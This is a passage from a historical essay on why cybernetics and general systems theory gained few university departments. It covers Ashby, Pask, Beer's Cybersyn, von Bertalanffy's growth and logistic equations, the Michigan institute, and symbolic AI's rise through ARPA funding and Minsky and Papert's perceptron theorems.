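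Ashby worked as a clinical psychiatrist and research pathologist from 1930 to 1959, according to the University of Illinois Archives, and developed his cybernetics in his spare time. He did have contact with computer researchers. In 1946 he asked the National Physical Laboratory whether its planned computer, the ACE, could model the brain. Turing, who was helping to design it, urged him to use the ACE instead of building a special machine, and offered to help. But the ACE project stalled, and in 1948 Ashby finished the homeostat, his self-adjusting machine, without a computer.

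Ashby worked alone, without a mathematical colleague at the hospital who might have caught a problem in his argument about randomness earlier. At the Macy conference of 1952 he argued that a machine could outplay its designer at chess by generating moves at random. Jerome Wiesner of MIT objected that searching a pack of cards at random is no better than going through it in order, and may take longer because the searcher can look at the same card twice. Ashby later conceded in his journal that his emphasis on randomness was "misplaced", but Husbands and Holland report that the paper was already in press. William Hick of the Ratio Club published much the same objection as Wiesner's.

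Ashby became director of the Burden in 1959, but his British career soon ran into difficulties, and von Foerster offered him a professorship at Illinois. There he had doctoral students of his own, including Roger Conant, his co-author on the theory of regulation.

### Pask and Beer

Gordon Pask earned his living through System Research, a company he founded in 1953 with his friend Robin McKinnon-Wood. Their first machine, Musicolour, picked up a musician's performance through a microphone and used it to control coloured stage lights. If the music became repetitive, the lights gradually stopped responding, so the performer had to try something new. The Self-Adaptive Keyboard Instructor, or SAKI, trained people to operate card-punching machines. It measured how quickly and accurately a trainee typed each character, then gave less time and fewer hints for the characters the trainee had mastered.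 For a London exhibition in 1968, Pask built the *Colloquy of Mobiles*, a group of hanging machines that signalled to one another with light and sound while visitors joined in with torches and mirrors.

Pask also worked on the Fun Palace, a public building planned for London in the early 1960s but never built. Andrew Pickering, the historian of science, describes it as a big shed with movable parts that would sometimes suit what visitors wanted to do and sometimes prompt them to do something else. System Research depended on contracts that paid for projects but not permanent posts, some of them from the American military. Pask did train successors, notably Ranulph Glanville and Paul Pangaro, but they took their doctorates at Brunel University because a company cannot award degrees.

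Stafford Beer had a more conventional career. He ran an operational research group at United Steel in Sheffield, which used mathematics to improve production, and left in 1961 to start a consulting firm. *The Science of the Unknowable*, an essay by Pickering (2004), covers his early plans for an automatic factory that would adapt to changing conditions, and his attempts to use living organisms, including those in a pond, as its computer. He never got this to work in a steel mill. His Viable System Model was more practical. Modeled on the human nervous system, it divides an organization into five levels, from the production units to the board. Each level should negotiate with those above and below it instead of simply passing orders down.

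In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official in Salvador Allende's government in Chile, invited Beer to apply the model to the industries that the state was taking over. The project was called Cybersyn. Every day, factories were to send production figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer would compare them with the expected values. If a figure was abnormal, the computer would alert the factory's managers first, and refer the problem upwards only if they failed to solve it in time. Beer's team also built a prototype control room with seven chairs and wall displays. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and which roads were open. This was a success, though it owed more to the telex machines than to the computer or the theory behind the project.

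The military coup of September 1973 ended Cybersyn. In *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, an interview by Davenport (2021), Pickering says that the project "hardly got started", so nobody knows whether it would have improved the economy. But he credits it with producing a group of management cyberneticians who are still active. One of them, Raúl Espejo, helped run the project and later taught in British universities. Beer thus trained people during a political crisis, but most organizations that hired him wanted advice and had no reason to pay for apprentices.

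### Pickering's explanation

In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), Pickering argues that cybernetics turned up in such unusual places because of the kind of field it was. The review *Cybernetics in Action* quotes his description of it as "antidisciplinary and interinstitutional". In his account, sciences such as physics study a world that can be known, whereas the British cyberneticians thought the world would always surprise them. They therefore studied how things adapt to what they cannot predict. That problem arises with patients, factories and theatre audiences, so a cybernetician could work on it in a hospital, a business or an arts centre.

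Pickering calls the field's lack of discipline both a strength and a weakness, in a passage of his book quoted by Carrigan (2019) in *Cybernetics and the dual-edged sword of disciplinarity*. Cyberneticians were free to start in new directions, but they couldn't impose standards on research or offer newcomers a career. In the 2021 interview, Pickering says there were no jobs or obvious sources of funding for the second generation, which he calls "one very mundane reason" for the field's decline.

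In a talk to the Cybernetics Society, published as *Pickering's Cybernetics*, Pickering (2025) described the lack of a regular social basis as "the great unsolved problem" for cybernetics. He called for conferences, films, art shows, new academic units and even new universities. He also blamed later cyberneticians for dropping the machines and practical projects that had made the subject exciting. He said his own small-scale attempt to bring a wider group together had worked well at first but then "fizzled out".

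The talk makes the strong form of Pickering's earlier explanation harder to accept. If cybernetics belonged outside universities by nature, it's unclear why it should need new ones. Pickering also conceded that he had been wrong to look for a common essence in the work of Ashby, Walter, Beer, Pask and Bateson, and that he had "made up my own story" of what they shared. That story may still be a good guide to their machines, but it is weaker evidence about why they lacked university posts, since he based it on selected work by five people.

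Their choices favour the plainer account. Ashby wanted a formal society and took a professorship when Illinois offered one. Pask taught at Brunel, and Walter wanted universities to offer a suitable degree. Beer fits Pickering's account best, because his work required real organizations, such as a steel company, which a university could hardly have provided.

Pickering's account helps explain why there were so few posts. A medical faculty could judge Walter's brain recordings, but it had no obvious way to judge a robot dancing in front of a mirror, let alone compare it with a machine that taught typing or a plan for the Chilean economy. Because the work was so varied, it was hard to say what a professor of cybernetics should teach, or whom to appoint when the first one retired.

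Working outside universities probably helped originality. Husbands and Holland credit Walter with pioneering the use of whole mobile robots to study how brains work, an approach that became prominent in AI only decades later. He was paid for his EEG work, so he didn't have to justify his robot tortoises to a department. But Turing developed his theory of how chemical reactions could produce biological patterns while he held a post at Manchester, and Barlow did his work on the retina at Cambridge. Universities could apparently tolerate unusual ideas from people they had already hired for other work.

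The freedom of working outside the universities was also most useful to people who already had a profession or a paying client. Ashby could work on the homeostat in the evenings because he earned his living as a psychiatrist. A student who saw the tortoises at the Festival of Britain and wanted to build better ones would still have had to take a degree in another subject and find a job in it.

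## General systems theory, a parallel movement

General systems theory developed alongside cybernetics in the 1950s. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, an Austrian biologist, began it as a search for laws that hold for systems of every kind, whether their parts are molecules, animals or firms. The movement had an open scientific society almost from the start, whereas Ashby failed to persuade the Ratio Club to become one. It soon had a yearbook and a large research institute too. It dealt with many of the same problems as cybernetics but did not depend on Wiener or the Macy Foundation. If either was the main reason cybernetics gained so few departments, general systems theory should have done better.

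### Organisms as open systems

In the 1920s, biologists were explaining organisms by breaking them down into cells and chemical reactions. Von Bertalanffy (1968) recalled in *General System Theory* that he thought this left out organization, the most important feature of living things. Parts behave differently together than they do alone, so biologists also have to study the relations between them.

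Von Bertalanffy's first substantial theory concerned open systems, which exchange matter with their surroundings. Conventional physical chemistry dealt with closed systems, which change until they reach equilibrium. A living cell constantly breaks down and replaces its material, and it stays roughly the same only because the two processes balance. Von Bertalanffy called this a steady state. His theory resolved the old puzzle of why organisms seem to defy the physical law that disorder increases. That law applies to closed systems, whereas an animal can keep its order by taking in matter rich in energy.

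An equation for animal growth, which he first published in 1934, shows how such a system behaves. The animal's length l increases through a constant build-up E and decreases through a breakdown proportional to the length itself:

dl/dt = E − kl

Growth stops when the two processes balance, at a length of E/k. If E is 10 cm a year and k is 0.5, the final length is 20 cm. Hatchlings of 4 cm and 8 cm will measure about 10.3 cm and 12.7 cm after a year, and both will measure about 19.9 cm after ten. Von Bertalanffy called this "equifinality", meaning that a system can reach the same end from different starting points. The equation contains only present processes, and the animal needs no foresight to reach 20 cm, although some biologists had taken such behaviour in embryos as evidence of a guiding life force.

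### How it differed from cybernetics

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had also explained how behavior can seem purposeful without foresight, but they did it with feedback. Von Bertalanffy thought feedback was only one way in which organisms regulate themselves. A thermostat needs a sensor, a setting and a connection to the boiler, which someone has to put in place beforehand. An animal can grow to 20 cm as the growth equation describes without anything measuring how far it still has to grow. He thought nerves and hormones worked by feedback, on top of a more primitive regulation in the chemistry of the cell. He complained that cybernetics had led American biologists back to treating the organism as a machine.

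Von Bertalanffy also insisted that the two movements had separate origins. *The History and Status of General Systems Theory* (von Bertalanffy, 1972) traces cybernetics to technology and the feedback circuit, and his own work to biology and the interaction of many parts. He rejected the suggestion that systems theory had come out of the war effort. He also classed cybernetics as one part of a general theory of systems, which Wiener's followers had little reason to accept because they had a universal science of their own.

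The distinction is harder to maintain in the mathematics. The growth equation can be rewritten as dl/dt = k(20 − l), where the rate of growth is proportional to the remaining error, the distance from 20, just as it would be under a simple feedback controller. Von Bertalanffy conceded in 1972 that the two descriptions are sometimes interchangeable, and noted that the usual equations for predators and prey can be redrawn as feedback circuits. Although the movements disagreed about what regulates an organism, a student who had learned the mathematics of one already knew much of the other's.

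### One equation for a population and a chemical reaction

Von Bertalanffy's main evidence for general laws was that the same equations kept turning up in unrelated sciences. In one of his examples, the growth of a quantity Q depends only on how much of it there already is. He wrote the rate of growth as a power series and kept the first two terms:

dQ/dt = aQ + bQ²

If b is negative, Q follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. With a = 1 and b = −0.01, Q grows at a rate of 9 when it is 10, 25 when it is 50, and 9 again when it is 90, and it stops growing at 100.

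For a population, Q is the number of animals, a is their rate of increase when food is plentiful, and the second term is the effect of crowding. The same curve describes a chemical reaction whose product speeds up its own formation. Suppose a molecule of raw material can turn into product when it meets a molecule of product. If Q of the C molecules are product, C − Q are raw material. The rate of the reaction is then kQ(C − Q), or kCQ − kQ², which is the population equation with a = kC and b = −k. Setting C at 100 and k at 0.01 gives the same figures as before. Von Bertalanffy extended the idea to railways. Railways bring industry and traffic, which require more railways, until the country has enough.

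The shared equation explains why growth in both cases is fastest at half the final level and then slows, and it lets an ecologist use a chemist's solution. But it doesn't explain what sets the limit or how to change it. In the reaction vessel the limit is the amount of material. On an island it might be food, nesting sites or disease, and the curve could look the same in all three cases.

Von Bertalanffy largely accepted this. He called his shared laws homologies, to distinguish them from mere analogies, such as likening a plant's growth to a crystal's. He considered analogies scientifically worthless, and particularly disliked comparing a state to an organism, because it made the citizen as insignificant as a single cell. He also held that a homology was not yet an explanation, because explaining a case required its specific laws.

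His derivation nevertheless made the logistic law look more fundamental than it is. Keeping only two terms of a power series is safe while Q is small, but the curve levels off when Q is large, and he gave no general reason to ignore the remaining terms there. The two cases share an equation because growth per unit is assumed to fall in a straight line as Q rises. A chemist can derive that straight-line fall from how the molecules react, while an ecologist has to check it for each population.

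### A society and a yearbook

Von Bertalanffy's first paper on the general theory was in proof in 1945 when the war destroyed the journal issue meant to carry it. He lectured on the subject afterwards, and *Beginnings of General System Theory* identifies two articles from 1950 as his earliest published references to it. In 1953 the economist Kenneth Boulding wrote to him that he had reached much the same conclusion from the social sciences. Boulding thought many others had too, but the boundaries between disciplines kept them from finding one another.

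Von Bertalanffy and Boulding met colleagues with similar interests in 1954–55 at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which the Ford Foundation had just opened near Stanford. They included Ralph Gerard, the physiologist from the Macy conferences, and the mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport. *Thinking in systems* (O'Neil, 2025) describes how the Center encouraged research on "problems of organization" that could apply to both organisms and institutions. Von Bertalanffy and Boulding won the Center's financial support for a theory that promised to solve such problems and unify the social sciences.

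Von Bertalanffy dates the Society for General Systems Research to the 1954 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The society, now called the International Society for the Systems Sciences (ISSS), dates the idea to 1954 and the formal founding to 1956 in its *History*. Either date is at least eight years before the founding of the American Society for Cybernetics. The founders first named their society after general system theory, then chose Society for General Systems Research as "less pretentious". *The Science of Synthesis* (Hammond, 2003) counts a fifth founder, James Grier Miller.

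The society began publishing its yearbook, *General Systems*, in 1956, with Rapoport as an editor. It published many kinds of working papers and avoided a rigid policy, because von Bertalanffy thought a young field needed ideas and exploration. In the first volume, he and Boulding debated the meaning and politics of systems thinking. Outsiders could therefore follow the founders' disagreements in print, which they could not do for the first five Macy conferences. But because the yearbook included such different work, newcomers could not easily learn from it what counted as good work.

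The society aimed to find laws and models common to different fields, encourage theory in fields that lacked it, reduce duplicated effort and improve communication between specialists. None of these aims required a university to create a degree or a post.

The society survived and took its present name in 1988. Members of von Foerster's Illinois group attended its meetings in the late 1970s. The society's members still debate what they have in common. In *Systems Thinking*, Henning and Chen observed that the phrase brings "understanding nods and smiles" at the society's gatherings, and asked how far people there mean the same thing by it.

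### The institute at Michigan

Miller had spent three years at the University of Chicago with a team drawn from subjects as far apart as history and physiology. In 1955 he and several colleagues moved to the University of Michigan, where the state legislature had approved a Mental Health Research Institute within the medical school's psychiatry department. He told the student newspaper that social science could eventually be translated into the language of physical science (Dingler, 1955, *MHRI Plans Research In Behavioral Science*). He wanted an "integrated general behavior theory", admitted that it would be rudimentary at first, and hoped it would give people "control over ourselves".

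Gerard and Rapoport joined him, and Boulding later worked there. Umpleby calls the institute the leading American centre for general systems research in the 1960s. It published the journal *Behavioral Science* from 1956.

By March 1958 the institute had 22 professional staff, working throughout an old boarding house from the garret to the basement. According to Michigan Daily's *Mental Health Institute Asks New Home* (1958), the federal government was to pay about half the cost of a new building, but the legislature had yet to approve a similar sum. In one experiment, people pressed buttons in different orders to find out how to light a central bulb. Small groups took longer than individuals but asked fewer unnecessary questions. In another, a machine gave people as much information as they could handle and then a little more. Other staff studied tranquillizers and stimulants. A psychologist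 or pharmacologist could have done any of this work without believing in a general theory of systems.

The new building opened in 1960. SNAC's *University of Michigan. Mental Health Research Institute*, an archival history, records that the institute offered seminars and laboratory experience to medical students, graduate students, psychiatry residents and postdoctoral scholars. These people were training for other professions. Miller stepped down as director in 1967, and the university appointed successors without a break into the 1990s.

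The institute outlived its founder, but its research moved towards the biology of the brain. Gavin (2020), in *Exploring the mind's mysteries*, a history of mental health care at Michigan, describes psychiatry's wider turn to biological treatments and the end of state support for the university's psychiatric programmes, with marked changes from the 1970s. The institute became the Molecular and Behavioral Neuroscience Institute and then, in 2019, the Michigan Neuroscience Institute.

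### Berlinski and the empty equations

Critics accused general systems theory, like cybernetics, of relying on vague analogies. In *On Systems Analysis* (1976), the philosopher David Berlinski made the more technical argument that its theorists defined a system so broadly that the word excluded almost nothing, and that they displayed a good deal of mathematics without getting results from it. He also criticized the computer models of the world's population and resources that had become famous a few years earlier.

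Von Bertalanffy's most general equations are an easy target for this criticism. They state that each quantity in a system changes at a rate that depends on all the quantities:

dQᵢ/dt = fᵢ(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ)

From this he could show that a system may settle down, oscillate or move ever further from equilibrium. But which of these happens depends on the functions f, which he did not specify. The equations rule out very little until someone specifies those functions, as a biologist might do to produce a theory of how a fish grows.

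Von Bertalanffy had died in 1972, but he had already answered similar objections. Critics had told him that his shared laws were no more remarkable than the fact that two and two make four for both apples and galaxies. He replied that the simple growth laws were only illustrations, and that the real work lay in unsolved problems about systems with too many interacting parts to treat separately but too few for statistics. He was right that such problems existed, but identifying them did not solve them. In 1972 he pointed to progress in the theory of stability, which can sometimes show whether a disturbed system will return to equilibrium without solving its equations. This mathematics was substantial, but its central method dated from 1892, and by his own account it had advanced mainly through problems of control and the work of Soviet mathematicians.

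Bertalanffy had a better answer to the complaint that general systems theory explained nothing in particular. Economists, he said, can explain a market "in principle" even though they cannot predict the price of a share. He argued that such an explanation is better than none, and that it becomes a full theory once someone supplies the missing values. The difficulty for his movement was that an economist or a biologist would usually supply those values and publish the result in their own field.

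He also defended purely verbal models, arguing that people must recognize a problem before they can formalize it. This argument is sensible and applies to much of what his colleagues wrote, but relying on it means giving up the claim to mathematical rigour that Berlinski attacked.

### What the comparison does to the explanations

Few universities created departments of general systems theory. Von Bertalanffy reported in 1968 that "systems science" was quickly becoming an established part of the curriculum, but mainly in engineering, where building missiles and spacecraft required people who could combine parts from many technologies. He had mixed feelings about this success because he had wanted to overcome specialization, and the new courses were turning systems theory into "another of the hundreds of academic specialties".

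Neither Wiener's character nor the Macy format can explain this outcome. Wiener's quarrel with McCulloch did not divide the systems theorists, and his refusal of military money did not limit their budget. The society had regular public meetings and a yearbook, and the Michigan institute had laboratories, permanent staff and students in its seminars. Wiener's character and the Macy format may still have harmed cybernetics, but removing them would probably not have been enough to produce departments.

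The two movements were not independent. They drew on the same American universities in the same decades, and Gerard belonged to both. Comparing them therefore can't separate the causes they shared, such as leaving the facts to other disciplines, relying on members who already had careers in those disciplines, and disagreeing about fundamentals. Umpleby cites a dissertation by Eric Dent, who identified eight ways the systems fields went beyond classical science, such as attention to self-organization and the observer. Each field adopted its own combination, so they could not agree even on the main questions.

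Michigan's experience also suggests that a permanent institute at MIT might not have saved cybernetics. The institute would have had to replace Wiener and McCulloch when they retired, and without graduates in cybernetics it would have had to hire from engineering, mathematics or neurophysiology.

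## Competition with symbolic artificial intelligence, 1955–1970

In 1955 artificial intelligence (AI), like cybernetics, had no degrees, departments or graduates. By 1970 it had large laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and a secure place in the new computer science departments. Most of the research was symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Its founders took up questions that cyberneticians had been asking since 1943 and, like many cyberneticians, relied on military money, so their success helps to show what cybernetics lacked.

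### A name for the Dartmouth workshop

John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, planned a summer workshop with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) requested two months' work by ten people. It started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

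In substance the proposal stayed close to cybernetics. One of its seven topics was "neuron nets", and it listed Pitts and McCulloch among the people who had worked on them. Shannon had attended three Macy conferences. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on neural nets and built a machine to simulate how they learn. But the four men did not use the word "cybernetics" in their plan, and they thought the main obstacle was writing good enough programs, not the capacity of the machines. The Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500, although its officers had doubts, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999).

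Much later, in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book edited by Brian Bloomfield, McCarthy wrote that one reason he invented the term "artificial intelligence" was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought the cyberneticians' concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

McCarthy was recalling this 33 years after the proposal. His draft of the review dates from July 1988, when AI was well established and he was complaining about how outsiders wrote its history. Allen Newell, who attended the workshop, gave a different reason in *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991). He thought McCarthy had made up the name partly out of frustration with Shannon and others, though he admitted he had no direct knowledge of this. Both reasons could be true. McCarthy also reported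 that Minsky, who disagreed with Wiener's ideas, acknowledged the influence of McCulloch and Pitts.

Under the new name "artificial intelligence", researchers did not have to defend the wilder claims that people had made for cybernetics, though people soon made wild claims for AI too.

### Two ways through a maze

McCarthy's complaint about analogue feedback reflected a real technical difference, which a maze can illustrate. A symbolic program starts with a map, stored as a list of junctions and the corridors between them, and works out a route before anything moves. One standard method is A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968 for planning the routes of the robot Shakey. For each junction it has reached, the program counts the steps from the entrance and adds the fewest steps it could take to reach the exit if there were no walls. It then explores from the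 junction with the lowest total.

Suppose the entrance leads to junction A after 2 steps and to junction B after 3. Without walls, the exit would be 6 steps from A and 3 from B, so a route through A takes at least 8 steps and one through B at least 6. The program tries B first. The only way on from B leads to C, which is 7 steps from the entrance and at least 3 from the exit, so a route through C takes at least 10. The program therefore goes back to A and finds a corridor that reaches the exit in 6 more steps. This route takes 8 steps, fewer than any route through C, so the program has proved it is the shortest and can stop without exploring the rest of the maze.

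Newell, the political scientist Herbert Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw had already used search to prove theorems in logic. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that their program, the Logic Theorist, represented reasoning as a tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to drop unpromising branches.

An adaptive network can learn the maze without a map. Suppose a machine can recognize each junction and has two connections for it, one that makes the machine turn left and one that makes it turn right. Both connections start with a strength of 1, and the probability of each turn is proportional to the strength of its connection. Whenever the machine reaches the exit, it adds 1 to the strength of every connection it used. If only the left turn at a junction leads to the exit, the chance of turning left there is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one success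 and 9/10 after eight. In a maze with two such junctions, the machine's chance of getting through is 25% on its first run and 81% after eight successes.

The network needs many trials, and it may settle on a long route that happened to work early on. If someone blocks a corridor, it has to unlearn the old route, whereas the symbolic program needs only a corrected map and another search. But the program's designer has to know the layout in advance, and Ashby's homeostat worked without that kind of knowledge.

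### The conferences on self-organizing systems

People who favoured different methods still went to the same meetings. The first conference on self-organizing systems, whose order arises from the interaction of their parts and not from an outside plan, took place in Chicago on 5 and 6 May 1959. Yovits and Cameron (1960) edited its proceedings, *Self-Organizing Systems*. According to Asaro's *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, Minsky, McCarthy, Newell, Simon and Shaw attended, as did McCulloch, Pask, von Foerster and Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, a learning network.

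Von Foerster explained self-organization in terms of what a system takes in from its surroundings, much as von Bertalanffy had explained order in living things. Asaro points out that this justified studying self-organization but gave researchers no guidance on which experiments to do.

In *The Natural History of Networks*, Pask (1960) compared the student of a self-organizing system to a naturalist who gives an elephant a bun and sees it stand up. Unlike a physicist studying a gas, the naturalist cannot state laws for the elephant and can report only on his own dealings with it. Newell and Simon were meanwhile writing programs meant to reproduce human reasoning step by step, and it is hard to think of a result that would have satisfied both Pask and Newell.

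Asaro finds it striking that these people presented their work as part of one scientific movement, some years before they drew sharp distinctions between AI, cybernetics and neural networks. Some researchers moved between the groups. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen became interested in "learning machines" and "self-organizing systems" around 1960. Nilsson (1984), in *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center*, recalls that the team Rosen gathered eventually became a major centre of AI research. Nilsson joined it to work on neural networks and later helped develop the A* search algorithm.

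Members of von Foerster's laboratory organized another conference in June 1960, at Allerton in Illinois. By the mid-to-late 1960s, computer simulations dominated the talks on self-organization, and the organizers had lost interest in purpose-built analogue machines. Asaro attributes AI's separation from cybernetics partly to struggles over funding and partly to the ordinary process of forming a discipline.

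### ARPA's money and its terms

In the 1950s, modest military grants funded both camps. The Navy paid for Rosenblatt's perceptrons, while the Air Force and the Navy supported Newell and Simon. At MIT in 1957, McCarthy and Minsky made an informal agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who had protected McCulloch's group at the Research Laboratory of Electronics. Wiesner gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", and they agreed to supervise some of the six mathematics graduate students the laboratory supported.

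Far more money became available in 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) set up a computing office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He had argued that the military was building large command systems without supporting the science behind them, and he considered AI part of that science.

At MIT, ARPA's main grant went to Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer. The National Research Council puts the project's budget at $2.3 million a year and says about a third went to AI, with few specific objectives. That third was roughly $770,000 a year, about a hundred times the whole Dartmouth grant.

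McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1962 and applied to Licklider for a contract. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), he recalls that Licklider hesitated because the two had been close colleagues at a consulting firm. McCarthy suggested an outside review, but Licklider didn't arrange one and eventually gave him a small contract. McCarthy later received a larger grant for a computer that cost about as much as thirty years of one person's work. ARPA never gave him everything he asked for, but its officials never criticized or tried to influence what he did with the money.

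At Carnegie, ARPA supported computer science as a whole, and the university did not keep separate accounts for AI. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, ranks Carnegie well behind MIT and Stanford at first, but Newell later said that nothing like ARPA's support "had been in our wildest imaginings". The column also repeats a report that the agency spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

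Cybernetic groups continued to depend on older military offices. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Perceptron's Fall*, Marvin Denicoff, who ran information sciences at the Office of Naval Research, later remarked on the gap between the office's support for Rosenblatt and ARPA's larger support for symbolic AI. The size of the gap is uncertain. The terms of support also differed. An Air Force contract with von Foerster's laboratory specified a particular machine for analysing sound, which went to an Air Force base when it was finished. The Navy withdrew its support from the laboratory without warning at the end of 1963.

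McCarthy admitted in his 1988 review that AI had been fortunate. He thought it would have grown much more slowly if its founders had had to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and electrical engineers. ARPA hardly consulted such people, so a few well-connected researchers could get money for work that established scientists might have rejected. Cyberneticians had no comparable patron after the Macy Foundation.

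### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's perceptron had a grid of light sensors, a layer of association units wired to the sensors at random, and an output unit. The output unit added up the adjustable weights of the active association units and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. A trainer showed the machine examples and changed the weights only when the output was wrong, raising the weights of the active units if the output unit should have fired and lowering them if it should not have. If any set of weights could classify all the examples correctly, this procedure was certain to find one after a finite number of corrections.

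For some tasks no such weights exist. In the simplest case, a unit with two inputs must fire only when exactly one of them is on. Let the weights be a and b and the threshold t. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

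In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert extended this kind of reasoning to pictures. One problem was to decide whether a figure is all in one piece. A figure might consist of three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. It is in one piece if one link goes up and the other goes down, but if both go the same way, one bar is left unconnected.

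Suppose each association unit covers only a small area, so that none covers both ends. The left end then adds L to the total if its link goes up and L′ if it goes down, and the right end likewise adds R or R′. The rest of the figure is always the same, so the threshold t can allow for it. To recognize the connected figures, L + R′ and L′ + R must both exceed t. To reject the others, L + R and L′ + R′ must both be no greater than t. But each pair adds up to L + L′ + R + R′, which cannot be both greater than 2t and no greater than 2t.

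Minsky and Papert also considered units connected to points scattered across the whole picture. They proved that if there is any fixed limit on how many points each unit can be connected to, a perceptron cannot solve this problem for a large enough picture. They also proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark points is odd or even only if at least one unit is connected to every point in the picture.

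The proof assumes that each unit takes input from at most k points. Averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the points makes the total a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of dark points. To give the right answer every time, this total must cross the threshold whenever the number of dark points rises by one, or n times in all. A polynomial of degree k can cross the threshold at most k times, so k must be at least n.

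These theorems apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. The fixed nets that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943 could distinguish one active input from two because they could have units between the input and the output. But nobody had a good general method for training these units. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would prove "sterile", and they presented this as an intuitive judgement.

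The book probably made it easier to reject neural network research that was already in difficulty, and Rosenblatt's death in 1971 removed its best-known defender. In the popular account, given in IISc Connect's *The Perceptron*, the book triggered the first "AI winter", a long break in neural network research with reduced funding. The timing doesn't fit very well. Rosen's group at SRI had been struggling with overlapping figures by the mid-1960s and was already moving towards symbolic methods, and *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* shows that AI as a whole grew in the 1970s. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that symbolic AI's rise as an institution produced the "official" reading of the dispute, on which researchers had to abandon neural networks. That seems right about the reading, but the theorems were sound regardless of symbolic AI's institutional position.

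### Why symbolic AI pulled ahead

There is some evidence that AI's founders deliberately excluded their rivals. McCarthy wanted to keep his distance from Wiener, and *Conjoined Twins* describes how AI's leaders drew firm boundaries in the 1960s to keep out some topics and approaches they had inherited from cybernetics. ARPA awarded money through personal contacts, so outsiders had no regular way to compete for it.

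But there is little evidence of a plan to exclude cybernetics in the early years. The Dartmouth proposal included neural nets, and both camps attended the 1959 meeting in Chicago. *Computers and Thought*, an influential 1963 collection edited by Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, and Julian Feldman, had sections on pattern recognition and automatic learning. The camps became sharply divided only after AI researchers had funding and posts to defend, so exclusion probably widened the gap more than it created it.

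Symbolic AI also produced results quickly. By the summer of 1956 the Logic Theorist could prove theorems from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. A laboratory could copy such a program onto tape and run it on a similar machine with little or no change. To repeat work done on one of von Foerster's analogue machines, a laboratory had to spend several months building another, which might behave differently. This advantage of symbolic AI grew as computers became cheaper and easier to program.

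This explains why analogue machines declined, but digital computers can also simulate neural networks, and Rochester was doing so by 1955. The early results were also less impressive than they looked. Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, disappointed them when they applied the same methods elsewhere. In 1960 Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years, machines would be able to replace people in every function in an organization. Patrons in the 1960s funded symbolic AI largely for what it promised, as they had with cybernetics.

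Symbolic AI's alliance with computer science explains more. Stanford and Carnegie both established computer science departments in 1965, and Newell and Simon helped to found Carnegie's. The first professors came from mathematics, electrical engineering and campus computer centres, and they had to build the new subject from what they knew. AI's founders could therefore help decide what a computer scientist should study. Newell remarked that researchers who worked on continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering. There they belonged to an older discipline with its own curriculum, and their students graduated as electrical engineers.

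AI researchers also made tools that other computer scientists wanted. McCarthy invented the programming language LISP and garbage collection, which reclaims memory automatically, and promoted time-sharing, which became Project MAC's main work. Students whose AI research failed could still become good programmers, whom many employers wanted to hire. Neither Pask's company nor the Macy conferences had offered students a comparable fallback career.

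AI then acquired the usual signs of an established field. In 1966 AI researchers formed a special interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members by 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. The first large conference devoted entirely to AI met in Washington in May 1969, according to Nilsson's *Conferences, Books, and Funding* (2013). Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were four of the first 11 winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

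The effect of the alliance is difficult to separate from that of ARPA's money. The money arrived three years before the departments at Stanford and Carnegie were founded, and it paid for the computers and many of the students. The National Research Council credits the agency with creating a discipline that meets sociologists' usual criteria. But money alone might have produced only a few good laboratories. McCulloch was well funded at MIT in the 1950s but had no professorship or degree programme. McCarthy and Minsky started with a keypunch and a share of six graduate students.

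### The return of neural networks

In the 1980s researchers found a practical way to train networks with several layers. They replaced the all-or-nothing units with units whose output changes smoothly, so a small change to any weight makes a small change in the error. The training program works backwards from the output, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. A network trained this way can learn to tell one active input from two. David Rumelhart and James McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) became the standard work. Two years later ARPA, by then called DARPA, proposed to spend $390 million on neural networks over eight years, according to *Military Funding*, an online history. Trained neural networks have since become so dominant that, as *Conjoined Twins* notes, "AI" now refers almost exclusively to them.

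The later success of multilayer networks showed that Rosenblatt was right to believe a network could learn from examples what symbolic programmers tried to write down as rules. Minsky and Papert's theorems about single-layer perceptrons still hold, but their guess that networks with more layers would have similar limitations was wrong.

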